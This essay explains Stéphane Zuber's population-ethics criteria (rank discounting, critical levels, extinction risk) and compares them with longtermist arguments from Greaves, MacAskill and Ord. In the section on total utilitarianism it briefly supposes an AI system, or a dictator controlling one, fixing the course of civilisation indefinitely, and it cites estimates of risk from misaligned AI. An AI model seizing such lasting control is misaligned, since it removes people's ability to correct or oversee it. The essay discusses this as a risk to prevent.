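# Stéphane Zuber on future generations, human extinction and the case for longtermism

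## What do Zuber and the longtermists each ask about future generations?

Stéphane Zuber is an economist at the Paris School of Economics and the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He studies intergenerational equity, or fairness between people who live at different times, and applies it mainly to climate policy. Throughout his work, he asks how a society can treat people of all generations equally when its policies also change who will exist and how many people there will be.

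Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism, roughly, as the claim that making the long-term future go better is among the main moral priorities of the present. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, some of whom hold the stronger thesis that the far future should dominate many of today's decisions. Longtermists mostly ask the practical question of where money and effort do the most good, given how many people may still live. Zuber asks the more basic question of how to rank whole populations from worse to better. He builds rules for doing this, called social welfare criteria, and works out which ethical principles each rule satisfies or violates.

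### Equal treatment when the population can change

These criteria are based on lifetime well-being, a number that measures how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A life is worth living if its number is above zero. In the examples below, a life at 100 is excellent, a life at 1 is barely worth living and a life at −90 is terrible.

In this setting, a criterion treats generations equally if swapping the well-being levels of any two people, whenever they live, leaves the world exactly as good as before. For example, if someone born in 1950 has a well-being level of 30 and someone born in 2450 has a level of 60, the world would be just as good with the two levels reversed. A rule that discounts well-being by a fixed percentage for every year of delay fails this test, because it ranks the world higher when the earlier person has the 60. Economists call that percentage the rate of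 pure time preference.

In *Discounting and Intergenerational Ethics*, Zuber and his most frequent co-author, Marc Fleurbaey, also an economist, distinguish impartiality between generations from priority to the worse off, two ethical issues that are easy to confuse. Someone who gives no weight to when people live may still give extra weight to the badly off. If later generations turn out richer, that person will value an extra euro for them less because they are rich, not because they live later.

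Comparing different populations is harder. A carbon tax or a war changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations two policies lead to different people, and usually different numbers of them. Swapping well-being between two people doesn't help us compare a world of one billion people with a world of two hundred billion. Economists and philosophers have three standard criteria for that comparison. In what follows, *n* is the number of people who ever live and *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ are their levels of lifetime well-being.

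- Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ, so each extra life worth living makes the world better.
- Average utilitarianism ranks them by that sum divided by *n*, whatever the size of the population.
- Critical-level utilitarianism ranks them by (*u*₁ − *c*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *c*). The critical level *c* is the well-being at which an added life makes the world neither better nor worse.

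All three pass the swapping test, and when *n* is the same in every option they produce the same ranking. They come apart when *n* varies. Here are their scores for three populations, with *c* set at 10:

| Criterion | 1 billion people at 100 | 200 billion people at 1 | 1 billion people at −90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion | 200 billion | −90 billion |
| Average | 100 | 1 | −90 |
| Critical-level (*c* = 10) | 90 billion | −1,800 billion | −100 billion |

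In the first row, the huge population of barely good lives ranks highest. This is an instance of what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Problem with Longtermism*, Hyde restates it from Parfit's 1984 book as the claim that, for any world of equal and immensely happy lives, a world of lives barely worth living is better if enough people live in it.

A critical level of 10 blocks that result for lives at 1, since each of them now counts as a loss of 9. But these losses add up, so in the last row, 200 billion people whose lives are worth living score far below a billion people whose lives are terrible. Even if the terrible lives were worse, enough people at 1 would still score lower. Population ethicists call this the Very Sadistic Conclusion: for any population with terrible lives, some population with lives worth living is worse.

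No choice of *c* avoids both. If *c* is zero or negative, every life worth living raises the score, so enough lives at 1 will outscore any population of excellent lives. If *c* is positive, lives between zero and *c* lower the score, and enough of them will score lower than any population of terrible lives. Even with a positive *c*, a large population can outscore a smaller one whose lives are much better. At *c* = 10, a hundred billion people at 11 score 100 billion, more than the billion people at 100. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 11 is, which is why defenders of critical levels argue over where to set *c*.

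Average utilitarianism avoids both conclusions but has faults of its own. Adding a billion people at −50 to the billion at −90 raises the average from −90 to −70, so the theory counts creating a billion lives of suffering as an improvement. It also makes the value of an extra life depend on how well everyone else fares, including people who died thousands of years ago.

### The argument for strong longtermism

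In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) provisionally use total utilitarianism, the criterion that gives the most weight to the number of future people, for their calculations. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued the paper in June 2021, and a later version is the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Greaves and MacAskill hold that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or a donor should spend money, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They also hold that most of the benefit of each such option comes in the far future, which begins roughly a hundred years after the decision.

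The longtermists' argument needs a rate of pure time preference of zero, or close to it. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the great number of people in the far future would stop mattering. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. They report that almost all moral philosophers agree on a zero rate, but that economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting experts that they cite, 38 per cent supported a zero rate. Zuber agrees with the longtermists on this premise, because his equal-treatment condition also rules out pure time preference.

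The size of the future is measured by its expected population, which is the number of possible people, each weighted by the probability that he or she will exist. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, and the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years. If humanity lasts a million years with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. Greaves and MacAskill call this their restricted estimate because it gives no credence to space settlement or conscious digital beings. A low estimate of 10¹⁸ corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity settles the Solar System. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as the minimum for any reasonable view.

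These figures differ so widely because an expected population weights the population in each scenario by its probability. A 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected population, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives per century for a hundred million years multiplies the restricted figure by a hundred. The largest scenario to which someone gives any real credence therefore tends to determine the result, and two careful people can differ by ten orders of magnitude because one considers interstellar settlement slightly more likely.

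A large future gives no reason for action if nobody can affect it. Most effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable, and Greaves and MacAskill grant that for many decisions the far future therefore gives no reason for action. But they argue that some actions change the odds between "persistent states", conditions that tend to last a very long time once the world is in them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Humanity's survival is another, if its expected duration is as long as they think. A small change in the probability of extinction rather than survival therefore has an effect that lasts as long as those states do.

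The longtermists then compare benefits per dollar. They use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as an approximate ceiling on near-term good. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways to reduce catastrophic risk, one of which is preventing pandemics. They put the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that chance by a hundredth. Each $100 then lowers the probability of extinction by about 2 in 10¹⁶, which they multiply by the expected population to convert it into lives.

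| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Safety of advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Every row beats bednets on the main and low estimates, but on the restricted estimate only AI does, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill write that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI row. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that a billion dollars, well spent, would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. They also show that their conclusion fails if there are 10¹⁴ future people, the AI risk is 0.001 per cent and a billion dollars removes 0.001 per cent of that risk. In that case $100 saves 0.001 lives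 and bednets win. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that this is contentious. They say that their argument may also depend on another controversial assumption, about how to treat very small probabilities.

### How far the argument depends on total utilitarianism

Greaves and MacAskill concede that if the only way to help the far future were to prevent extinction, the case for longtermism might depend on a contested view in population ethics, such as total utilitarianism. A person-affecting view holds, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction leaves nobody in the future to be worse off, so on this view the absence of later generations is at worst neutral.

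The longtermists answer with a different kind of catastrophe, one that leaves a vast population in place but makes its lives worse. In their example, an AI system, or a dictator who controls one, fixes the course of civilisation for as long as civilisation lasts. Preventing this would improve the lives of a large and roughly fixed number of future beings, which most theories of population ethics count as good. This holds even if humanity's future will be bad on balance, because a bad future can still become less bad. The longtermists add that aversion to risk strengthens the case for reducing catastrophic risks, and that giving priority to the worse off has much the same effect.

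The answer works for its own example, but anyone who relies on it can no longer point to extinction as the main reason to care about the long term. They must argue instead that people today can steer the quality of life of distant generations, which is harder to show empirically than that NASA can find asteroids. The robustness discussion also doesn't test a criterion under which each further life counts for less as the population grows, a gap Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge when they leave other variations for future research. Zuber has spent much of his career on such criteria, especially rank discounting, which gives the most weight to the worst-off person and progressively less to each person further up.

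### Ord on extinction, MacAskill on survival

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) relies less on a single calculation. He gives several reasons to prevent extinction, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others. Extinction would kill everyone alive. It would also end projects that earlier generations handed down in trust. A civilisation that gambles with its own survival is imprudent, much as a reckless person is. And if no other intelligent life exists, the loss would matter on a cosmic scale. People who reject total utilitarianism can accept these reasons too, but none of them provides a number like 10²⁴, so they don't settle how much a society should pay for a given reduction in risk.

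Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, with about 1 in 10 from AI that its makers fail to align with human values. He offered these as personal estimates meant "to show the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. The total has often been reported as the chance of human extinction, as in the headline *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). But existential catastrophe also includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential that leaves people alive, so the figure is too high to use as the probability of extinction in a model like Zuber's.

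Almost four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed four of the risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. He judged that climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading well below the worst scenario and climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. On pandemics, he weighed faster vaccine development against weak institutions and low spending on preparation. On AI, he thought the kind of system at issue had changed and the race between companies had intensified.

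MacAskill has moved furthest from extinction as the central concern. In *What We Owe The Future*, he rests longtermism on three premises: that future people matter, that they may be very numerous, and that people today can improve their lives. He does not mention survival in any of them. His 2025 essays, published by the research group Forethought, directly address the difference between ensuring survival and improving the future. His summary of them, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does.

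An invented example shows why he cares about the second factor. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.8 and a surviving humanity achieves half of the best it could. The future is then worth 0.4 of the maximum. Making survival certain raises this to 0.5, whereas making the surviving future as good as possible raises it to 0.8. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, claims only that the two kinds of work deserve priority of a similar order, since improving the future is probably less tractable than ensuring survival. Multiplying the two factors also doesn't settle how the value of a surviving future depends on the number of people in it, and the three criteria above all differ on this.

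### Where the two sides have met

Zuber and the longtermists know each other's work. The Global Priorities Institute published a paper on catastrophic climate change by Zuber, Fleurbaey, Aurélie Méjean and Antonin Pottier in its working-paper series, which also included Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In 2021 Zuber, Greaves, MacAskill and Ord, with 25 others, published a statement on how much weight the Repugnant Conclusion should carry.

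The word "longtermism" does not appear in the titles of Zuber's papers. The closest item in his *Curriculum Vitae* (April 2026) is an unfinished paper with his doctoral student Rémi Turquier, "Long-run discounting is ethically robust". Despite its title, the paper need not conflict with the zero discount rate on well-being that longtermists need. An economist can count everyone's well-being equally and still discount benefits to later people because they will be richer, or because humanity may not last long enough for them to exist.

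## How much is a larger future worth under Zuber's criteria?

Zuber's criteria grew out of a problem that arises even if the number of people never changes. Suppose every generation has a well-being of 10, and the present one can give up 1 unit so that each later generation gains 0.005. A utilitarian who does not discount approves of this once there are more than 200 later generations. With enough later generations, the same reasoning justifies any sacrifice for any gain, however small. Someone who cares only about the worst off refuses, even if every later generation would gain 1,000, because the sacrifice would make the present generation the worst off.

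In *Justifying social discounting* (2012), Zuber and Geir Asheim, an economist at the University of Oslo, look for a rule between these extremes. They recall James Mirrlees's finding that undiscounted utilitarianism could require people to save up to half their net income for later generations, and John Rawls's complaint that it may demand heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for richer ones. Most economists avoid these demands by discounting well-being by date. Zuber and Asheim discount by rank instead. They order the generations from worst off to best off and multiply the value of the first generation's well-being by β, the second's by β², and so on, with β between 0 and 1.

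If β is 0.99, the combined weight of all the generations above the worst-off one can never exceed 99 times its weight, however many there are. The present generation's loss of 1 is therefore worthwhile only if each later generation gains more than about 0.0101. No number of generations gaining 0.005 each would justify the loss, but at least 70 generations gaining 0.02 each would.

If each generation is better off than the last, ordering generations by rank is the same as ordering them by date, and the rule gives the same results as ordinary discounting. But if climate change leaves a later generation worse off than the present one, that generation gets more weight, and the discount rate on benefits to it becomes negative. Zuber and Asheim conclude that a society more averse to inequality should discount the future more in the first case and less in the second.

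### Adding people to the ranking

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, apply the idea to individuals and let their number vary. A population's score is

Σ βʳ (u(x[r]) − u(c)), summed over the ranks r = 1, 2, …, n.

Here x[r] is the lifetime well-being of the person at rank r, counting up from the worst off, u is an increasing function that turns well-being into value, and c is a critical level of zero or more. Asheim and Zuber prove that this is the only kind of rule that satisfies a set of seven axioms. Three of the axioms are technical or uncontroversial, such as the axiom that a population is better if well-being is higher at some ranks and lower at none. The other four determine the rule's form.

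- *Independence of the worst off.* If two populations share a person who is no better off than anyone else in either, removing that person from both leaves their ranking unchanged.
- *Independence of the best off.* The same holds for a shared person at the top, but only if the two populations are the same size.
- *A critical level.* Adding someone at c is neutral if nobody in the population is above c.
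- *Egalitarian equivalence.* If one population is better than another, there is some level of well-being at which equal populations, including arbitrarily large ones, fall between the two.

Egalitarian equivalence limits the value of population size. A hundred people at wellbeing level 10 have a total of 1,000, and a hundred at level 9 have a total of 900. Under total utilitarianism, no fixed positive level keeps an ever larger population between those totals, because its total grows without bound. The axiom therefore excludes total utilitarianism and allows only criteria under which the value of adding people at a given level approaches a limit.

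Asheim and Zuber do not fix β, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose β is 0.99, c is zero and value equals well-being. A hundred people at level 10 then score about 628. A second hundred at the same level adds only about 230, and the total stays below 990 however many more are added. The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a population at level 1 always scores less than 99, however large it is, while just eleven people at level 10 score about 104.

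The minimum well-being a newcomer needs to avoid lowering the total score also rises as the population grows. If someone with well-being below 10 joins the first hundred, that person takes rank 1 and everyone else moves up a rank, which cuts their combined score by 1 per cent, or about 6.3. The newcomer needs a well-being of at least about 6.3 to offset this. For *n* people who all live at level *x*, the minimum is *x*(1 − βⁿ). At level 10, it rises to 8.7 with two hundred people and to more than 9.99 with a thousand.

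The limit also applies to bad lives. A thousand people at −10 score about −990, and a trillion score almost the same. Anyone who accepts the limit as a reason not to be swayed by the number of happy people must also accept it for miserable people.

### What happens to astronomical numbers

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use the term "arguments from astronomical scale" for reasoning that one option makes far more difference to the value of the world than another because it affects far more individuals. This inference is strong if the value of the world is a sum to which each life contributes independently, as under total and critical-level utilitarianism, but it may fail under rank discounting.

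In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people live at well-being level 1, and someone can either raise them all to level 2 or create a number of new people at level 1.5. Creating the new people is better under total utilitarianism if there are enough of them, but the improvement is better under average utilitarianism whatever their number. Under the rank-discounting formula, with c at zero and value equal to well-being, enough new people outweigh the improvement if 1 − β is below about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, but no number does if it is larger.

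The same holds for the three sizes of the future that Greaves and MacAskill use. The table gives the score of a population in which everyone is at level 1, calculated from the formula with the same simple assumptions. Total utilitarianism would give each population a score equal to its size.

| 1 − β | 10¹⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10²⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
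| 10⁻²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |

In the top row, it makes almost no difference whether the future holds a hundred trillion people or ten billion times as many. In the bottom row, rank discounting gives nearly the same scores as total utilitarianism. The axioms require only that β be less than 1, so they allow both rows. Asheim and Zuber prove that the rule approaches critical-level utilitarianism as β nears 1. As β nears zero, it approaches a rule that compares the worst-off people first and uses the next rank only to break a tie. Rank discounting therefore weakens the argument from numbers only for someone who has a reason to set β low enough.

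### How critical levels differ

Critical-level utilitarianism has no such limit, so a future with ten billion times as many people at the same level matters ten billion times as much. But its value can be negative. If *c* is 2, a future of 10²⁴ lives at level 1 is vastly worse than no future at all. A longtermist who accepts this criterion can keep the astronomical numbers, but must show that most future lives will be above *c* before counting a large future as good.

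Rank discounting can also have a positive critical level, but the total loss from adding people at any given level below it is then limited. With *c* at 2 and β at 0.99, any number of people at level 1 have a total score no lower than −99. Nine people at −10 score about −103, so they rank below any number of people at level 1. The formula therefore avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion even with a positive *c*.

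Asheim and Zuber also ask how many people should exist if they must share a fixed stock of goods and each needs an amount *s* for life to be just worth living. With *c* at zero, the critical-level rule is a form of total utilitarianism, and for one standard choice of *u* the ideal population is the one in which each person has twice *s*. The ideal population is smaller under rank discounting. If the best-ranked person's weight is about half that of the worst-ranked, for instance, each person has about 2.4 times *s*. Under average utilitarianism, the ideal population is a single person who has all the goods.

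Their wider comparison of the criteria includes results on the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, according to which a population of people with excellent lives, however large, is worse than a single person with a slightly better life.

| | Rank-discounted | Total | Critical-level (*c* > 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
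| Avoids the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a life not worth living always makes things worse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a life worth living never makes things worse | No | Yes | No | No |

### Newcomers, majorities and the dead

Philosophers call the principle in the last row Mere Addition. Asheim and Zuber defend violating it by arguing that extra people with low but positive well-being may increase inequality. They also cite Erik Carlson's proof that Mere Addition and a weak preference for equality together lead to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who values equality and wants to avoid that conclusion has to give up Mere Addition in some cases.

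This defence is good when the newcomer is badly off, but much weaker when a thousand people live at 10 and someone at 9.99 joins them. Inequality barely changes, yet the score still falls when β is 0.99. Tarsney and Thomas make this objection with what they call the Snobbish Conclusion: adding a person with an excellent life, together with any number of people with even better lives, can make the world worse if enough people already have lives slightly better than the first person's. In another of their examples, many people live at level 100. If there are 1,200 of them and β is 0.99, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at the top gets almost no weight.

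Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, objects that rank discounting neglects majorities in the same way. In his example, the discount factor is equivalent to a β of about 0.99 and *u* is the square root of well-being. The formula then ranks a million people at 100 above a population in which one person has 90, 999 have 100 and 999,000 have 300, so a gain of 10 for one person outweighs a loss of 200 for 999,000 others. Sakamoto's alternative combines the average with extra weight for people below a threshold and adjusts the balance between the two as the population grows.

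Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, acknowledge this drawback but argue that the alternatives are no easier to accept. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden described a "tyranny of aggregation", in which tiny gains for enough well-off people justify a large loss for the worst off, and a "tyranny of non-aggregation", in which a small gain for the worst off justifies losses for any number of others. Asheim and Zuber show that, under their basic axioms, avoiding both means giving up replication invariance, the requirement that two populations keep their ranking when every person in each is copied the same number of times.

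For example, with β at 0.99, one person at 9 and another at 20 together score 28.5, while two people at 10 score 19.7. With a thousand copies of each population, the equal one scores higher, at about 990 against 891. Asheim and Zuber consider this reversal acceptable when population size can vary. They also show that the weights need not shrink geometrically. A simple rank-dependent rule in their class avoids the Repugnant, Very Sadistic and Reverse Repugnant Conclusions if its weights have a finite sum and the second-worst-off person has some weight.

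Another difficulty is that people whom a decision cannot affect may still change whether it counts as good. Suppose that a hundred people will live at 10 and we could add one person at 7. If only these people count, the addition is good, since 7 is above the bar of 6.3. If a hundred people who lived at 10 in the past also count, the bar is 8.7 and the same addition is bad. If those past people lived at 1 instead, they make no difference, because the axioms allow us to ignore the worst-off people when they are common to both options, whatever the population sizes. We can ignore the best-off people common to both options only when the options contain the same number of people, which is never the case when deciding whether to have a larger future.

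How much history matters therefore depends on how well past people lived. Roughly a hundred billion humans have been born so far. If nearly all of them were worse off than anyone in the futures being compared, their number does not affect the ranking. Tarsney and Thomas also count other animals, and conservatively estimate that more than 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Their number would not affect the ranking either if their lifetime well-being was lower than that of every future person. In their 2018 paper, Asheim and Zuber accept that a consistent planner must count the dead and anticipate the population policies of the far future.

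### How close to 1 must β be?

Both the limit on numbers and the neglect of majorities depend on β. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson try to determine its value using a judgement they expect most readers to share. They suppose that 120 billion past people had an average wellbeing of 1, that a billion people have lives at 2, which is excellent by present standards, and that a trillion future people will live at 10. They suggest that adding one more happy present-day professor at 2 would surely not make this history worse.

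Under rank discounting, that judgement requires β to be at least 0.999999999999777. The past people don't affect the bar because they are the worst off, and the trillion people at 10 set it at 10(1 − βⁿ), which must be no higher than 2. With that β, a population of 1.13 trillion people ranks above one of ten billion people who are a hundred times better off. Total utilitarianism needs just over a trillion people for the same result. Rank discounting still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its general form, but Spears and Stefánsson argue that anyone who finds total utilitarianism repugnant should object to this ranking too.

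At the lowest β their calibration allows, no future can be worth more than about 4.5 trillion lives at full weight, so 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ lives at the same level would be worth practically the same. But the required β depends on how large a future one assumes. If 10²⁴ people will live at level 10, the same judgement about the professor requires a β so close to 1 that their future keeps about 90 per cent of the value total utilitarianism gives it. A longtermist who expects such a future and shares the judgement can therefore accept rank discounting and lose little of that value.

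Defenders of rank discounting can reject the judgement or cap the value of well-being, as Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge. A cap brings the value of the professor's life closer to that of a life at 10, which allows a lower β, but it also means that very large gains for people who are already well off add almost nothing. It also limits the value of numbers less than one might expect. Even if the professor's life had 99 per cent of the value of a life at 10, the formula would still give the assumed future more than a fifth of its undiscounted value. In an earlier draft, *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), Spears and Stefánsson note that critical-level views escape the argument, because on those views the value of adding the professor does not depend on how anyone else lives.

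### The 2021 statement on the Repugnant Conclusion

The case for rank discounting also depends on how much it matters to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues take up this question in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, the 2021 statement that Greaves, MacAskill and Ord also signed. The 29 authors, who include Asheim and Fleurbaey, agree on three claims:

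1. An approach to population ethics is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Avoiding that conclusion is not a necessary condition for even a minimally adequate approach.
2. Many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but this is no reason to doubt that ethics and value theory exist or are coherent.
3. Other properties of an approach are important, deserve weight and may prove decisive.

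The signatories neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. They also leave open whether a life worth living is a well-defined idea, and whether it is desirable for a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Their reasons differ. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers. Others read the impossibility proofs in population ethics as arguments for the conclusion, or doubt that the choice it describes could arise in practice. The statement is therefore not evidence that Zuber has become a total utilitarian, or that the longtermists who signed it are total utilitarians.

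It is consistent with the 2014 paper, because a property can count in a theory's favour without being a requirement. Asheim and Zuber can still treat avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a merit of rank discounting, but they cannot dismiss total utilitarianism on that ground alone. They have to weigh that merit against rank discounting's violation of Mere Addition and its neglect of large majorities, neither of which is a problem for total utilitarianism.

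## How should society value a change in the probability of extinction?

Zuber's work contains two conflicting answers to this question. A criterion that he and Asheim proposed in 2016 caps the value of any future, and beyond a certain size, a larger future reduces the value of extra protection against extinction. In later papers with Dean Spears, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, he defends an additive rule. Under that rule, the same protection is worth ten times as much if the future contains ten times as many equally good lives.

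### Counting people by their chance of existing

In *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, Asheim and Zuber (2016) extend rank discounting to people who may never exist. They describe each possible person by a level of lifetime well-being and a probability of existence. Someone with equal chances of a good life and a bad one becomes two possible people, each with a probability of 0.5. They justify this by arguing that, over centuries, the kind of society people are born into may matter more than the risks they face within their own lives.

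To score a prospect, line up all the possible people from worst off to best off, whichever outcome they belong to, and give each a width equal to his or her probability of existence. If one person has a 50 per cent chance of living at level 2 and another is certain to live at level 5, the first occupies the line from 0 to 0.5 and the second from 0.5 to 1.5. The length of the line, ν, is the expected population. The score is

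∫ e^(−δρ) (u(x[ρ]) − u(c)) dρ, with ρ running from 0 to ν.

Here x[ρ] is the well-being of the person at position ρ, and the rank discount rate δ > 0 sets how fast the weights fall along the line. If everyone is certain to exist, the formula gives the same ranking as the riskless formula with β = e^(−δ), so a δ of 0.001 corresponds to a β of about 0.999.

The central axiom compares prospects with the same expected population. One prospect is better than another if well-being is at least as high at every position on the line and higher at some. For a single person who is certain to exist, the axiom is first-order stochastic dominance, a standard requirement on choices between lotteries.

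As δ approaches zero, the criterion approaches discounting each generation's well-being by the probability that it will exist. The Stern Review, the British government's 2007 report on the economics of climate change, discounted in this way. Suppose that population is constant and each generation has a 99 per cent chance of following the one before. The hundredth generation then has a weight of about 0.37, its probability of existing. With one person per generation, a δ of 0.01 and well-being that rises over time, rank discounting lowers that weight to about 0.20. If well-being falls over time, rank discounting favours later generations and so counteracts the discounting for extinction risk.

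### What one percentage point of survival is worth

Suppose that ten people are certain to exist and that *N* more will exist if humanity survives. For everyone, u(x) − u(c) equals 1. δ is 0.001, and a policy raises the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent. The table applies three rules to these invented numbers.

| Future people at stake (*N*) | Total utilitarianism | Asheim and Zuber's 2016 criterion | Rank discounting within each outcome, then averaging |
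|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | practically 0 | 9.9 |

With 1,000 future people, the policy raises the expected population from 510 to 520. With 10,000, the expected population rises from 5,010 to 5,110, ten times the increase. But these extra people come so far along the line that they get almost no weight. The gain in value peaks at about 7.2 when *N* is near 2,000 and falls after that.

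This is because the score, which is (1 − e^(−δν))/δ when everyone lives at this level, can never exceed its cap of 1/δ, or 1,000. An expected population of 5,010 already scores 993, so little remains to gain. If one of the ten present people fell to the critical level, the score would drop by about 1. With 10,000 future people, the policy is not worth that one person's loss, whereas under total utilitarianism it would be worth the same loss for all ten.

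Increasing the chance of survival has this low value when the chance is already high. But with 10,000 future people, raising the chance from zero to 1 per cent adds a value of about 94, almost as much as under total utilitarianism.

The decline comes from ranking people from different outcomes together, not from rank discounting alone. If we apply rank discounting separately to the people in each outcome and then average the scores, as in the last column, the gain levels off at 9.9 and never falls.

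### The costs of pooling people across outcomes

Asheim and Zuber acknowledge several awkward consequences. If everyone has the same well-being and is certain to exist, only total numbers matter, so ten billion people alive for 100 years are as good as one billion alive for 1,000 years. The criterion is also neutral towards risk in those numbers, so at equal well-being, 10,000 people for certain are as good as a one-in-a-million chance of ten billion. The cap does not change this, because it applies to the expected population.

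A higher risk of extinction can even be an improvement if well-being is falling. For example, suppose 1,000 present people have a well-being of 10 and another 1,000 people will have a well-being of 2 if humanity survives, with δ at 0.001, *c* at zero and value equal to well-being. The score is about 6,320 if extinction is certain and 3,590 if survival is certain. Survival scores lower because the later people, whose lives are worth living, take the lowest ranks and so reduce the weight on everyone above them.

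The criterion can also lead to inconsistent choices over time, because people in outcomes that never happen still affect the ranking. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the population is 4,000 (heads) or 100 (tails), with everyone at well-being level 10, and society can add one person at level 5 if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the expected population is 2,050, and a newcomer must be at about level 8.7 to raise the score. After tails, the 4,000 people drop out of the calculation, and the newcomer needs to be at only about 0.95. A planner would therefore decide before the toss not to add the person, but want to add them after tails.

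Asheim and Zuber suggest two ways to handle the criterion's inconsistency. A planner could let choices depend on what might have happened, if that information can be summarised in a manageable way. Or the planner could accept the inconsistency and plan with later choices in mind, which means giving up some of the original goal. To address the criterion's indifference to risk in population size and its weak support for survival, they propose counting parents' concern for their descendants as part of the parents' own well-being. Each generation would then be better off if the next one were larger and lived well. They leave these ideas to future work.

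### Aversion to catastrophe and to inequality

Zuber had earlier studied the opposite attitude to population risk, catastrophe aversion, with the economist Antoine Bommier. A catastrophe-averse society prefers ten billion lives for certain to equal chances of five billion and fifteen billion equally good lives. One way to express this is to value an outcome with *n* equally good lives at (1 − e^(−kn))/k and then take the expected value. With *k* at 0.001, this gives the gains in the last column of the table.

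Such a rule can also favour earlier generations without any pure time preference. It gives more weight to a benefit in the outcome where humanity soon dies out, because so little else of value exists there. People alive now exist in that outcome, whereas distant generations exist only in outcomes that already contain a great deal of value. This discounting can be hard to tell apart from the ordinary kind. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015) show in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* that a risk-averse model and a standard discounted one can fit the same economy as long as pollution creates no risk of collapse.

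*Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2015) focuses on inequality within each outcome. Its criteria replace each unequal distribution with its equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. They then take the expected value across outcomes. For example, if value is the square root of well-being, one person at 1 and another at 9 are together as good as two people at 4. This method separates aversion to inequality from aversion to risk, which the 2016 criterion cannot do.

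It can also give no value to the number of people. In the simplest version, the equivalent level alone determines how good an outcome is. Raising the chance of survival in the example above is then worth nothing, whether 1,000 or 100,000 people are at stake, because everyone lives at the same level in every outcome. The full class of criteria is more flexible about population size.

### The additive answer

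Spears and Zuber defend expected critical-level utilitarianism in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population* (2021; published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2023). This rule adds up g(*u*ᵢ) − g(*c*) for everyone in an outcome, where *u*ᵢ is a person's well-being, *c* is the critical level and g is an increasing function. It then takes the probability-weighted average of these sums across outcomes. If g flattens as well-being rises, the rule gives priority to the worse off.

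Spears and Zuber give three derivations, all of which assume that society ranks prospects by the expected value of some measure of how good each outcome is. The first adds an axiom called "no leveling down for probabilistic lives". Suppose that one possible person would have a wellbeing level of 2 and another a level of 1, and that society can shift some probability of existence from one to the other. The axiom requires society to favour the person who would have the better life. Criteria based on the equally distributed equivalent can violate this when the better life would create inequality with a third person.

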